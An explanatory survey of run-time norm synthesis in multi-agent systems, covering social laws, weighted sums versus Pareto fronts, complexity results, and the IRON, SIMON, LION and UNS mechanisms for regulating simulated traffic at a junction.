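# Run-time synthesis of norms in multi-objective multi-agent systems

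## Norms, conflicts and competing objectives in a running system

A multi-agent system is a group of programs, robots or simulated people that share a space or a resource and choose their own actions. Two driverless cars that reach a junction at the same moment are a small example. They collide if both drive on, and may wait for each other indefinitely if both stop. Each car is an agent with objectives, which are quantities it tries to raise or lower, such as travel time. The collision and the standstill are both conflicts, meaning unwanted states that the agents' joint actions produce. If one of the two vehicles is an ambulance, the agents are heterogeneous, meaning that they differ in type, and a minute's delay is far more serious for the ambulance. A rule that only prevents the crash does not settle which vehicle should wait.

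Norms are rules for such situations. A norm forbids, requires or permits an action when a stated condition holds, and an agent can break it. The norms in force at a given time make up the normative system. Norm synthesis is the automatic creation of norms by a mechanism that observes or models the agents. It can happen at design time, before the agents start, or at run time, while they operate.

*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) compares rules with other ways to prevent collisions between robots that share a building. A single programmer could write the code for every robot and foresee every encounter, but adding a robot would then mean reprogramming the rest. Robots on a collision course could instead appeal to a central controller or negotiate with each other, but the appeals might overwhelm the controller, and negotiation might be necessary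 at every step. A convention of keeping to the right prevents all head-on collisions without a controller or negotiation, and each robot still plans its own route.

### The form of a norm

The standard form of a norm pairs a condition with an action that is forbidden, required or permitted when the condition holds. For example, if a car is approaching from the right, entering the junction is forbidden. Shoham and Tennenholtz use only prohibitions, each written as a pair (*a*, φ), where φ is the most general condition under which an agent may not take action *a*. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2021) uses a richer form with a deadline. One condition switches the norm on, another switches it off, and in between the agent must avoid something or bring it about. For example, a nearby siren could switch on a ban on entering the junction,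 which would last until the ambulance leaves, and a car that enters in the meantime would violate the norm.

A norm must govern an action that the agent controls. Dell'Anna and colleagues point out that "not colliding" cannot be a norm, because no car directly controls whether a collision happens. A speed limit can be a norm, and if records show that collisions always happen at very high speed, it may prevent them. Much of the difficulty of norm synthesis lies in translating the outcomes a designer cares about into actions that agents can choose whether to take.

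Norms that are sensible individually can also cause deadlock together. Suppose one norm requires cars to give way to the right and another requires them to give way to ambulances. A car with an ambulance on its left must wait for the ambulance, which must wait for the car on its right. Norms are incompatible (some papers say "unmatchable") if they apply in the same situation but should not all be obeyed because that would cause deadlock. Even a single norm can cause deadlock, as when four cars arrive at once from four sides and each must wait for the one on its right. Shoham and Tennenholtz saw that naive give-way rules quickly lead to deadlock, and needed a traffic law of eight clauses to avoid it.

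In *Automatic Synthesis of Dynamic Norms for Multi-Agent Systems*, Alechina, De Giacomo and colleagues distinguish two ways to implement a norm. Regimentation makes violations impossible, as when a system admits only authorised users. Enforcement leaves violations possible but attaches a sanction, either a penalty or a visible sign of disapproval. Where agents can break norms, the violation rate measures how far a norm governs their behaviour. It is the share of decisions in which agents break an applicable norm. The formal results below mostly assume regimentation or perfect obedience, so they address how hard it is to find suitable rules and leave open whether agents would follow them.

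### Whose objectives clash

Some trade-offs between goals arise inside a single agent. Shoham and Tennenholtz's robots travel on a square grid, and every restart after a stop takes extra time and energy. One of their traffic laws makes robots wait for long periods with their engines off. With few robots on a large grid of *n* rows and *n* columns, a trip that would take *n* steps on an empty grid takes about three times as long under this law but uses almost no extra energy. Without the compulsory wait, the trip takes only about 1.5 times as long if a restart takes 1.5 times as much time and energy as an ordinary step. When restarts use a lot of energy, the law with the wait still saves more energy. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes another such trade-off, in which an agent that learns by maximising a reward for its task may have to give up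 some of that reward to comply with norms.

A trade-off between agents determines which agent loses out. The ambulance saves time by making the other car wait, and better planning by either vehicle does not remove the conflict. Fairness is relevant here as a value, meaning a preferred state, which becomes an objective through a formula such as the difference between the longest and shortest average waits.

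An agent's objectives can also conflict with the system's. A car may gain by running the junction even though the system's objective is to have no collisions. The early theory of social laws assumed that agents would obey them, and Tennenholtz (1998) objected that some laws may be irrational for agents that come from different designers. A norm can also restrict agents more than the system's objective requires. In an example from Alechina and colleagues, a general ban on fast driving would stop young offenders from racing on the streets, but it would also slow ambulances. A ban that covers only the would-be racers prevents the races without slowing ambulances.

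These conflicts need different remedies. A robot's designer can decide alone how much time a unit of battery charge is worth. Priority at a junction needs a rule that binds both vehicles. If some agents would gain by breaking a rule, the system needs sanctions or a design that makes following the rule more beneficial to them.

### Weighted sums and Pareto fronts

Suppose a designer compares four rules for the junction on two objectives, the average wait of ambulances and the average wait of other cars. The table lists invented waits in seconds, where lower is better.

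| Rule | Ambulances | Other cars | Weighted sum, 0.3 on ambulances | Weighted sum, 0.7 on ambulances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance always first | 2 | 12 | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| Ambulance first unless a queue has formed | 7 | 8 | 7.7 | 7.3 |
| First come, first served | 10 | 4 | 5.8 | 8.2 |
| Give way to the right | 11 | 9 | 9.6 | 10.4 |

A utility function combines several objectives into one number, and the weighted sum is the simplest. With a weight of 0.3 on ambulances and 0.7 on other cars, "first come, first served" has the lowest total, 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8. With the weights reversed, "ambulance always first" has the lowest total. A weighted sum always produces a ranking, but the ranking depends on weights that someone has to choose.

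The alternative is to compare the rules without weights. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. "First come, first served" dominates "give way to the right" because both waits are shorter. None of the remaining three rules dominates another, so together they form the Pareto front, the set of options that no other option dominates. The front includes the compromise in the second row, which no weighted sum would select. "First come, first served" beats it when the weight on ambulances is below 0.5, and "ambulance always first" beats it when the weight is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, both score 7.0, which is better than the compromise's 7.5. However, the junction needs a single rule, and the Pareto front does not determine which of the three to use.

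Work on norms uses both methods. Alcaraz describes an earlier framework, AJAR, in which a judging component evaluates an agent's action against a moral value, turns the judgement into a number and combines that number with the task reward. If the combination is a weighted sum, a large enough task reward can outweigh any fixed penalty, so the weights determine how large the reward must be for the agent to break a norm.

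Dominance is enough to choose between two laws in an example from *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* (Shi and Naumov, 2025). Three factories must each dump waste into a river once every three days, and the fish die if all three dump on the same day. One law assigns each factory its own day, which takes six bans every three days. The other bans a different factory each day, which takes three bans. Both laws keep the fish alive, but the second leaves the factories more freedom, so it is preferable without any need to weigh safety against freedom.

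### Before the agents start, or while they run

Design-time synthesis works from a model of everything the agents can do. Shoham and Tennenholtz called a law useful if every agent that obeys it can always get from any important state to any other, whatever the other law-abiding agents do. A law that is too loose lets other agents get in the way, while one that is too strict forbids actions the agent needs. They proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete, so no known method finds one quickly in every case, although a proposed solution is quick to check.

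Their proof shows one reason the problem is hard. An action may have its intended effect only if the law bans a second action, but the agent may need that second action elsewhere on its route, so the designer cannot choose the bans one at a time. The problem becomes tractable when each state has few possible transitions, the number of important states is fixed, and short plans with predictable courses connect those states. It is NP-complete again if the number of important states is not fixed, the plans are not short, or their courses are not predictable. Shi and Naumov proved that finding the law with the fewest bans is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, even when the agents act only once, but they also showed how to approximate the minimum efficiently.

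NP-completeness does not imply that a problem takes exponential time to solve. Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI and Anthropic recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that one standard NP-complete problem requires exponential time. Whether a fast general method exists remains an open question.

Shoham and Tennenholtz noted that hard computation before launch may be acceptable, since the designer does it only once, provided the system does not change. They added that design-time synthesis is sometimes infeasible because the makeup of the agents is unknown in advance or changes over time. Kadir and Selamat (2019), in *A categorization of runtime norm synthesis in normative multi-agent systems*, treat change as the normal case. They hold that norms are never constant and that designers should not have to specify each one by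 hand.

A run-time mechanism can learn from behaviour instead of relying on the complete model. Dell'Anna and colleagues studied the exact version of this task. Each trace records the states the system passed through and is labelled good or bad, depending on whether the outcome was acceptable. The mechanism must find a norm that agents violated in every bad trace and in no good one. This problem is also NP-complete, as is finding the smallest change to an existing prohibition that makes it fit the traces. Working from data removes the need to foresee everything, but the exact problem is still hard, so a practical mechanism has to settle for norms that work well enough and correct them later.

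Sometimes no conditional norm fits the data. Suppose that a car may wait at the line for one time step but not for two. The good and bad traces then contain the same states in the same order, except that the bad trace repeats the first. Dell'Anna and colleagues use a pair of traces with this pattern to show that even a set of conditional norms may fail to separate good behaviour from bad, because such norms cannot count how many times a state repeats.

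### Norms that need a memory

The same limitation can make an objective unreachable. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, describe an ecosystem of producers and consumers in which no consumer's request should go unmet forever. Such an ecosystem might have one producer that makes one item at a time and two consumers that keep asking for it. A static norm always treats the same situation in the same way. If it forbids serving one of the consumers when both are asking, that consumer's request is never met. If it forbids neither, the producer may go on serving the same consumer forever. Huang and colleagues conclude that no static normative system guarantees the objective.

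A dynamic norm ensures that the producer serves each consumer in turn. Its internal state records whose turn it is. The norm forbids the producer to pass over that consumer, then moves on to the next. A queue that serves requests in order of arrival also works. Traffic lights similarly make two endless streams of cars take turns.

The result depends on what a condition can refer to. A static norm could also alternate if the description of the situation included who got the last item, but Alechina and colleagues consider it unreasonable to assume in general that the environment's state records the system's whole history. Dynamic norms are also hard to synthesise. Huang and colleagues proved that the problem is EXPTIME-complete, which means that no algorithm can solve it in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. For NP-complete problems, this has not been proven. Dynamic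 norms also differ from run-time synthesis. The turn-taking rule can be complete before the agents start, and it only switches among restrictions that its designer foresaw. If a new kind of consumer arrives with an urgent need, a person or a program has to write a different rule.

### With or without a central rule-maker

Agents can also develop norms themselves, without a central rule-maker. In this process, called norm emergence, a shared rule spreads as agents learn and interact. Shoham and Tennenholtz suggested it for systems that change, and asked whether agents could converge on a law by trial and error. Each agent must at least perceive its own surroundings, the outcomes of its encounters, and any sanctions through which others teach it. It does not need a view of the whole system, which it would rarely have. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a car's sensors cover only the vehicles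 nearby and do not reveal their destinations. Because no agent observes the overall result, the norm that emerges may suit the encounters agents experience but still serve the system badly. Dell'Anna and colleagues add that work on emergence typically assumes cooperative agents or some minimal standard of behaviour.

A central mechanism must observe the joint behaviour of many agents, detect conflicts, and connect them to actions that a norm could forbid. It also needs a way to announce norms, and sanctions if agents may ignore them. It can, however, do without the agents' private goals. Alechina and colleagues synthesise norms from only the available actions, the norms already in force and the system's objective, because information about agents' goals and preferences is often unavailable in an open system, where different organisations supply the agents. A mechanism can write rules that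 prevent collisions without this information, as IRON does when it derives traffic rules from the collisions it observes. To decide which of two vehicles should give way, it must also be able to identify at least which one is the ambulance.

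## IRON: writing traffic rules from observed collisions

IRON is a central mechanism that monitors simulated cars crossing a junction and writes a traffic rule when two of them collide. Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues presented it in *Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems* (2013). IRON starts with no rules and no model of the cars' behaviour, and runs while the cars are driving. It aims to produce a normative system that prevents collisions, contains no needless norms and stays unchanged for a long period.

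The designer provides a test for detecting collisions, a grammar that defines the possible norms, a test for whether a norm applies to a given car, and several numerical thresholds. At every tick, the simulation's unit of time, IRON observes the traffic, writes a norm for any new collision, scores the norms that cars have just followed or broken, revises the set of norms and broadcasts it to all cars.

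### From a collision to a norm

IRON receives partial views of the traffic, such as a single junction, in pairs, with one view from the previous tick and one from the current tick. If the current view contains a collision, the previous view shows the situation in which one of the cars should have stopped.

Each car perceives the cells on its left, in front of it and on its right. Suppose car A perceives a car on its left heading right and nothing in the other two cells. A moves forward, and one tick later the two cars collide. IRON then creates a norm that uses A's perception as its condition and forbids A's action. From then on, any car that perceives the same situation must not go. Because the condition refers only to what a car perceives, each car can tell for itself whether the norm applies.

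IRON could equally have started from car B, which perceived A on its right. The norm would then have made cars give way to the right instead of the left. Morales, López-Sánchez and colleagues describe how IRON chooses in *On-line Automated Synthesis of Compact Normative Systems*, the 2015 journal paper on IRON. If IRON has dealt with a similar collision before, it writes a similar norm. Otherwise it picks one of the cars involved and forbids what that car did. When all cars are alike, it matters little which one has to wait. If one were an ambulance, IRON might still pick it, because this step doesn't consider how serious a delay would be for each vehicle.

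The first norm may also fail to prevent the collision, and IRON may write a norm for each car involved before it finds one that works. It therefore has to keep evaluating its norms.

A simpler design would tell the cars only which states to avoid. Morales and colleagues concede that this would give the cars more freedom, but each car would have to work out how to comply, and the cars might then need to negotiate, which norms are meant to avoid.

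### Effectiveness and necessity

IRON keeps two scores for each norm. Effectiveness measures how well the norm prevents collisions when cars follow it, and necessity measures how far collisions result when cars break it. At each tick, IRON counts the applications of the norm (cases in which a car followed it) and the violations, and notes which of them ended in a collision. It then computes a reward for each score:

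effectiveness reward = (*w*₁ × safe applications) / (*w*₁ × safe applications + *w*₂ × harmful applications)

necessity reward = (*w*₃ × harmful violations) / (*w*₃ × harmful violations + *w*₄ × harmless violations)

In the experiments, *w*₁ is 1, *w*₂ is 5, *w*₃ is 2 and *w*₄ is 1, so a collision while a car is following the norm counts as much as five safe applications. If cars follow a norm safely eight times in one tick and collide once while following it, the effectiveness reward is 8 / (8 + 5) = 0.62, compared with 0.89 without weights. If cars break the norm seven times and three of those violations end in a collision, the necessity reward is 6 / (6 + 4) = 0.60, compared with 0.43 without weights.

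Each reward then enters a running average:

score at *t* = (1 − α) × score at *t* − 1 + α × reward at *t*

The parameter α lies between 0 and 1 and determines how quickly new evidence replaces old. The necessity score uses the same formula with its own parameter, β. In the 2015 paper, both scores start at 0.5. With an α of 0.1, the reward of 0.62 would raise a new norm's effectiveness from 0.50 to 0.51.

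Because IRON computes rewards separately for each tick, the weights affect a reward only when one tick contains both good and bad outcomes. If a single car follows a norm in a tick, the reward is 1 or 0 whatever the weights are.

If nobody ever breaks a norm, both counts of violations in the necessity formula are zero, and the reward is zero divided by zero. IRON can learn whether a norm is necessary only by observing whether cars that break it crash. In a fully obedient population, a norm's necessity would stay at its starting value of 0.5, which is too high for IRON to drop the norm and, with the thresholds of the 2013 experiments, too low for IRON to merge it with others. The method therefore depends on some disobedience, which is harmless in a simulation but would cause crashes on a real road.

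### A network of active and inactive norms

IRON uses a network to store every norm it has written. Links connect specific norms to more general ones that cover them. Each norm is either active or inactive, and the active norms make up the normative system that IRON broadcasts. Inactive norms stay in the network, so IRON can restore them later without observing the same collisions again.

Generalisation replaces several specific norms with one general norm. In an example from the 2015 paper, three norms forbid a car to go when there is another car in front, nothing on the right and an emergency vehicle on the left. They differ only in whether that vehicle is an ambulance, a police car or a fire engine. IRON can merge them into a single norm about emergency vehicles on the left, which it activates while deactivating the three specific ones. The example only illustrates the procedure, since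 all the cars in the experiments were of one type.

IRON merges norms only when it has written every specific norm that the general one would cover and all of them have performed well. It judges performance by subtracting the deviation of a norm's recent scores from their average. In the 2013 experiments, the result had to reach 0.6 for both effectiveness and necessity. Morales's doctoral thesis, *On-line norm synthesis for open Multi-Agent Systems* (2015), defines the deviation as the standard deviation of the most recent scores. A norm with an average of 0.70 would pass with a standard deviation of 0.05, which gives 0.65, but fail with one of 0.15, which gives 0.55.

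To decide whether to drop a norm, IRON instead adds the deviation to the average, and it drops the norm if the result is below 0.2 for either effectiveness or necessity. The wide gap between 0.2 and 0.6 keeps a norm from switching back and forth after every unusual tick.

If a failing norm is general, IRON specialises it by deactivating it and reactivating the more specific norms beneath it. Suppose a norm tells cars to give way to any vehicle on the left, but giving way to bicycles turns out to be unnecessary. IRON first splits the norm into one for emergency vehicles and one for private vehicles. It then splits the private-vehicle norm into one for cars and one for bicycles, and deactivates the one for bicycles. The norms for emergency vehicles and cars remain in force, whereas deleting the general norm would have removed them too.

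### The junction experiment

The 2013 experiments simulate two crossing roads, each with one lane in each direction, on a grid of 19 by 19 cells. Three cars enter at every tick, each with a random entry and exit point, and cars fill 41% to 48% of the cells. Morales and colleagues chose this density to produce many collisions. At each decision, every car has the same fixed probability of breaking the applicable norms.

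Each of the three cells in a norm's condition can take one of six values: a car heading in one of four directions, nothing, or "anything". This gives 6³ = 216 possible norms and 2²¹⁶ (more than 10⁶⁵) possible normative systems. IRON examines only a tiny fraction of these, because it writes norms only for collisions that occur.

Morales and colleagues describe in detail one run with a 30% violation rate. The first collision, at tick 13, led to the first norm. IRON first merged norms at tick 41, reducing them from nine to eight. It wrote its last new norm at tick 3,215 and made its last merger at tick 3,349, which left four norms. In all, it tried 16 specific norms and 20 normative systems. The table shows the four final norms, all of which require a car to stop.

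| A car must stop if there is | Effectiveness | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| a car on the left heading right | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| a car on the left and a car in front, both heading left | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| a car in front and a car on the right, both heading right | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| a car in front heading the same way | 0.83 | 0.33 |

Morales and colleagues ran 100 simulations with a violation rate of 30%, and IRON converged in all of them. The resulting normative systems had an average effectiveness of 89.73% and an average necessity of 73.15%. When several norms are involved in a collision, IRON cannot identify which one failed, so it lowers the effectiveness score of every one. A sound norm can therefore lose effectiveness because a nearby car broke a different norm, so the 89.73% average does not mean that one in ten applications of a norm ended in a crash.

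IRON has converged when the normative system has stayed the same for 10,000 ticks and no new kind of collision has occurred. According to the 2015 paper, collisions that follow a violation do not count, so cars that break 30% of the applicable norms continue to crash after convergence. IRON therefore finds rules that would prevent collisions if every car obeyed them.

The other experiments varied the violation rate from 10% to 90%, again with 100 runs for each rate. IRON converged in every run up to a rate of 50%, less often between 50% and 80%, and never beyond 80%. In the 2015 paper, it converged in every run only up to 40%, but the two limits are not directly comparable because the 2015 experiments used a slightly larger grid and a necessity threshold of 0.4 for merging norms. Both sets of experiments support the claim that IRON can learn from agents that often violate norms.

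In IRON, Morales and colleagues do not cover agents that disobey for a reason. The simulated cars break norms at random, so violations provide evidence about every norm. Drivers who broke only the norms that slowed them down would provide much less evidence about the others. The same group's evolutionary method, introduced in *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2017), looks for norms that rational agents are likely to adopt.

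### Preventive norms

The last norm in the table, which tells a car to stop when another car is directly in front and heading the same way, has a necessity of only 0.33. Breaking it is usually harmless because the car in front normally moves on, but occasionally that car stops and the one behind runs into it. Morales and colleagues call such norms preventive, because cars have to follow them "just in case" to eliminate collisions entirely. They call norms that score highly on both measures essential.

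The necessity of a preventive norm rises after a collision and falls during the harmless violations that follow. If necessity falls far enough, IRON deactivates the norm, and the next collision of that kind can reactivate it. At high violation rates, preventive norms keep switching between active and inactive, so the normative system never stays the same long enough to converge. This explains most of the failures above a violation rate of 50%.

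The threshold for dropping norms sets the balance between keeping the set of norms small and preventing rare collisions. Morales and colleagues tested several thresholds for the 2015 paper. A high threshold leaves a small set of norms that are nearly always needed, but the designer has to accept an occasional collision. A low threshold keeps any norm that prevents collisions, however rare they are. IRON ignores the severity of collisions, so it would rate a norm that prevents one death in a thousand violations the same as one that prevents a scratched bumper equally often.

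### Trip times and the missing objective

The 2013 paper also compares IRON's four norms with traffic lights. Each of the four incoming lanes had its own light, and only one light was green at a time. Both methods prevented all collisions. Trips took an average of 27.1 ticks under IRON's norms and 46.1 under the lights. A trip with no stops takes 19 ticks on average, so the average delay was 8.1 ticks with IRON and 27.1 with the lights.

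Much of this gain arises because IRON's norms stop a car only when another car is close by, whereas a red light stops it even if the junction is empty. The comparison also favours IRON because the lights in the experiment never let two opposite lanes go together, although many real ones do. The experiment shows that local rules can beat a simple fixed schedule at one small junction, but not how they would compare with well-timed lights or lights that respond to traffic.

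IRON's only objective is to avoid collisions, so the shorter trips are a by-product. Its scores do not include waiting time, fairness or the priority of one vehicle over another. A norm that causes long queues therefore scores as well as one that does not, if both prevent the same collisions. A deadlock in which every car obeys the norms and none can move does not count as a conflict.

Morales and colleagues acknowledge the limit in the 2015 paper and propose adding traffic flow as a second goal. They point out that the two goals conflict, because stopping cars to avoid collisions slows traffic, and moving them to clear a jam can cause collisions. Alcaraz describes a later mechanism by Riad and Golpayegani that addresses this problem with a utility function.

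### Fewer norms

IRON replaced BASE, an earlier mechanism published by the same group in 2011. BASE also learned norms from collisions, but it combined effectiveness and necessity into one number, so an unnecessary norm could survive if it was highly effective. A rule to stop in a harmless situation is one example. BASE also generalised from a single collision and deleted a failing general norm instead of splitting it.

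The 2015 paper measures compactness by counting the conditions in a normative system, where each condition describes one cell. With violation rates of up to 20%, IRON's normative systems were 30% to 40% more compact than BASE's. With violation rates between 30% and 60%, the reduction reached 70%, with an average of 10.5 conditions for IRON and 36.2 for BASE. This larger reduction partly reflects BASE's instability. BASE converged in only 72% of runs with a violation rate of 30% and in none above 40%, and it usually had many norms in force when it failed to converge. The smaller reduction is therefore the better guide to how well IRON merges norms.

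IRON merges specific norms into a general one only if it has already written a norm for every case the general one covers. If cars collide with ambulances and police cars but never with a fire engine, IRON never writes the norm for fire engines, so it cannot merge the other two into a norm for all emergency vehicles. Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues removed this requirement in *Minimality and Simplicity in the On-line Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems* (2014), which introduced SIMON, a mechanism that needs only two norms that perform well. SIMON finds the narrowest category that includes both of their terms, here "emergency vehicle", and immediately writes the general norm. If giving way to fire engines later proves unnecessary, SIMON creates the missing specific norm, marks it as inactive and splits the general one.

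SIMON has a shallow version, which compares only the active norms, and a deep version, which also looks inside them for specific norms it could merge. Morales and colleagues ran 200 simulations of each mechanism with a violation rate of 30%. IRON ended with an average of 8.76 norms and 18.3 conditions. The best version of SIMON, a deep one, ended with about five norms and seven conditions, or about 42% and 61% fewer. It scored 2.6% higher than IRON on effectiveness and 4.1% lower on necessity, and it took 14% longer to converge.

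SIMON was also more consistent. Its best version arrived at 30 different normative systems in 200 runs, and 70.5% of the runs ended in the same one. IRON arrived at 173 different systems. IRON had looked better in the 2013 results, which included only about 20 different systems per 100 runs at moderate violation rates and a published example with four norms, fewer than half of IRON's later average. The 2014 experiments accepted a normative system as stable after 4,000 ticks instead of 10,000, so IRON had less time to finish merging, which may explain part of the difference.

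### Fewer restrictions

A short list of norms can still be very restrictive. In a later set of experiments, SIMON's most frequent result was five general norms that together covered 18 specific ones. One of the five required cars to give way to traffic on their left, and another required them to give way to traffic on their right. When two cars meet at a right angle, one norm applies to each car, so both must stop, even though one stopping would be enough to prevent the collision.

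Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues presented LION, a mechanism for removing such duplication, in *Synthesising Liberal Normative Systems* (2015). LION checks pairs of specific norms that apply to two cars at the same time. The norms are substitutable if the cars collide only when both break their norms. They are complementary if the cars avoid a collision only when both follow their norms. LION can drop one of two substitutable norms but must keep both norms in a complementary pair.

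LION tells the two kinds of pair apart by recording how often cars avoid a collision when both follow their norms, when only the first does, and when only the second does. If the three rates are nearly the same after at least 20 observations of each case, LION treats the norms as substitutable. It then drops the one whose removal would break up fewer general norms, unless that norm is complementary to another. This test also relies on disobedience, because two of the three rates can be measured only when a car breaks its norm.

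Morales and colleagues compared LION with SIMON in 200 runs each. They call one normative system more liberal than another if it covers a proper subset of the specific norms the other covers. LION's result was more liberal than SIMON's most frequent result in 96% of runs. On average, it had 90% fewer substitutable pairs and covered 21% fewer specific norms (about 14 instead of 18). Effectiveness was slightly higher and necessity was 11% higher.

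The number of norms in force was almost the same, but their conditions were 28% longer in total, and LION took about 28% longer to converge. Dropping one specific norm often means splitting a general norm into norms with more detailed conditions. The cars gain freedom to move but have more to check before each step. The subset test avoids assigning a numerical value to freedom, but the designer still has to decide whether that freedom is worth the longer rules.

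### What the method needs

The 2015 paper lists several conditions that a system must meet before a designer can use IRON. IRON must be able to recognise conflicts and observe the agents' actions. Each conflict must be caused exactly one tick earlier by one of the agents involved in it. IRON would therefore not detect a driver who blocks a lane and causes a crash further back a minute later. Each conflict must also involve only a few agents, because IRON may have to try a norm for each of them.

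The grammar must also be small, because IRON's computing time grows in proportion to the number of possible norms, which grows exponentially as conditions cover more cells. With six possible values per cell, three cells allow 216 norms, and seven would allow 279,936.

A simulated online community in Morales's thesis also meets these conditions, and the same approach regulates it. Users upload content and complain about what they find inappropriate. Complaints take the place of collisions, and a norm can forbid certain users to upload certain kinds of content. Since one complaint is much weaker evidence than one crash, the thesis also introduces DESMON, which can be set to require more evidence that a norm is needed before putting it into force, whereas IRON acts after a single conflict.

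## UNS: choosing who gives way when several objectives count

IRON prevents collisions, but its scores don't reflect how long vehicles wait or which of them is an ambulance. Riad and Golpayegani (2021) extended it to cover both in *Run-time Norms Synthesis in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Systems*. Their mechanism, utility-based norm synthesis (UNS), still learns its rules from collisions. When several norms apply at the junction, UNS estimates how much waiting each would cause, applies the one with the best result for the system and ignores the others for that time step.

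UNS keeps most of IRON's design. A central unit still derives norms from the collisions it observes, and the effectiveness and necessity scores still determine which norms stay active. Riad and Golpayegani changed how many norms a collision can produce and added a way to choose between them.

### A norm for every car in the collision

After a new kind of collision, IRON creates a norm for only one of the cars, so a single random choice can determine which side has priority for as long as the norm stays active. Riad and Golpayegani call such norms biased because traffic builds up on the side that always has to wait.

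For each car in a collision, UNS checks whether a norm already forbids the car's action in that situation, and writes one if not. A collision between two cars can therefore produce a norm to stop for a car on the right and another to stop for a car on the left. IRON can also end up with both norms, but only through separate collisions. UNS produces only slightly more norms in total than IRON. In one run, UNS wrote 17 and IRON wrote 15.

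With both norms in the set, neither side has a permanent advantage. However, the two norms are incompatible, since neither car moves if both obey. UNS can create norms this way only because it later chooses between them.

Riad and Golpayegani describe this way of writing norms as fairer, in the sense that the rules give no side of the junction priority by default. They did not measure how evenly the waiting was spread across lanes or vehicles, and symmetrical rules can still spread it unevenly.

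### Counting the queue

At each time step, before the vehicles move, UNS lists the norms that apply in each view of the traffic. If more than one applies, it calculates the system's utility for each norm, applies the one with the highest utility and dismisses the rest.

The calculation includes the vehicles that would have to stop behind the one that gives way. In an example from Riad and Golpayegani, cars A and B are about to enter the same cell. If A stops, cars C, D, E and F must also stop, whereas if B stops, only G must.

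The system in their tests has two objectives: a short average wait for all vehicles and a short total wait for priority vehicles. The utility function combines them as follows:

utility = −[(*X*wt + *Y*wt) / (*X* + *Y*) + *Y*wt]

Here *X* is the number of ordinary vehicles and *Y* the number of priority vehicles, while *X*wt and *Y*wt are their total waiting times. The minus sign means longer waits give lower utility, so the best possible value is zero.

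Suppose there are 10 ordinary vehicles and one ambulance, B, on the road, and every vehicle that stops waits for one step.

| Vehicle that gives way | Ordinary vehicles waiting | Ambulances waiting | Average wait | Total ambulance wait | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 5/11 = 0.45 | 0 | −0.45 |
| B, the ambulance | 1 | 1 | 2/11 = 0.18 | 1 | −1.18 |

A gives way, although this holds up five vehicles instead of two. If B were an ordinary car and there were no ambulance, the utilities would be −0.45 and −0.18, and B would give way because its queue is shorter.

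The queue also matters when the ambulance is not at the front. If G is the ambulance, stopping B still gives −1.18, so A gives way. A and B are both ordinary cars in this case, so UNS could not distinguish them if it considered only those two. If the ambulance is D, in the queue behind A, stopping A gives −1.45 and stopping B gives −0.18, so B gives way.

When every wait lasts one step, UNS picks the option that delays fewer priority vehicles and, if there is a tie, the option that delays fewer vehicles overall. A designer could have written this rule by hand, without a utility function. For example, the utility is −0.91 if all 10 ordinary vehicles wait, which is better than the −1.09 that results if the ambulance waits alone. The same holds for any number of vehicles, because the average wait cannot exceed one step, while each additional priority vehicle that waits adds a whole step to the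 total.

### The exchange rate hidden in the sum

The utility function adds an average to a total, which gives the two kinds of vehicle very different weights. Riad and Golpayegani nevertheless describe it as unweighted, on the grounds that the system values all its objectives equally.

Let *N* be the number of vehicles on the road. If an ordinary vehicle waits one more step, the average rises by 1/*N* and nothing else changes. If an ambulance waits one more step, the average also rises by 1/*N*, but the total wait of priority vehicles rises by 1. These two increases add up to 1 + 1/*N*, which is *N* + 1 times 1/*N*, so one step of an ambulance's time counts as much as *N* + 1 steps of an ordinary vehicle's time.

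The exchange rate is 12 to 1 with 11 vehicles on the road and 51 to 1 with 50, though nobody chose either figure. When every wait lasts one step, the ambulance always goes first, so the rate matters only when waits differ in length. Suppose one option delays an ambulance by one step and the other delays ordinary vehicles by 20 steps in total. With 11 vehicles on the road, the ambulance's step counts as 12 ordinary steps, so the ambulance waits. With 50 vehicles, it counts as 51, so the ambulance goes first, even if the extra 39 vehicles are nowhere near the encounter.

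The choice between averages and totals has a large effect. Riad and Golpayegani use the average wait of emergency vehicles, not the total, when they explain the utility function in general terms. The table compares three unweighted sums for 100 ordinary and 12 priority vehicles, the ratio in their tests.

| Wait of all vehicles | Wait of priority vehicles | Cost of one ordinary step | Cost of one priority step | Exchange rate |
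|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Total | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | Average | 0.009 | 0.092 | 10.3 |
| Average | Total | 0.009 | 1.009 | 113 |

All three could be described as treating the two objectives equally, but a priority vehicle's time counts about 56 times as much in the last row as in the first. The choice can also change who gives way. With two totals, the utility in the earlier example is −5 if A stops and −3 if the ambulance stops, so the ambulance would have to wait.

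With two averages, the exchange rate is 1 + *N*/*Y*. It stays the same when traffic grows if the share of priority vehicles does not change, but each ambulance counts for less as that share rises. A designer who wants a fixed exchange rate can state it in the objective, for example by minimising *X*wt + 10*Y*wt, which makes one ambulance step worth 10 ordinary steps at any level of traffic. The designer has to defend the number 10, but other people can see it and object to it.

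Any such sum still fixes the trade-off between objectives before anyone has seen the alternatives. Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023), in *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, later replaced the sum with a search for the Pareto front, followed by a vote.

### When a single norm is not enough

Applying only one norm is the right response to a standoff between two cars, since one of them has to move. Riad and Golpayegani write that norms that apply together are "often" incompatible, which implies that sometimes they are compatible. Suppose a view of the whole junction shows two separate pairs of cars, each about to collide. One car in each pair has to stop. If UNS keeps only one norm for the whole view, it prevents one collision and allows the other. UNS has no test comparable to that of LION, published six years earlier, which learns whether cars need to follow both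 of two norms or only one.

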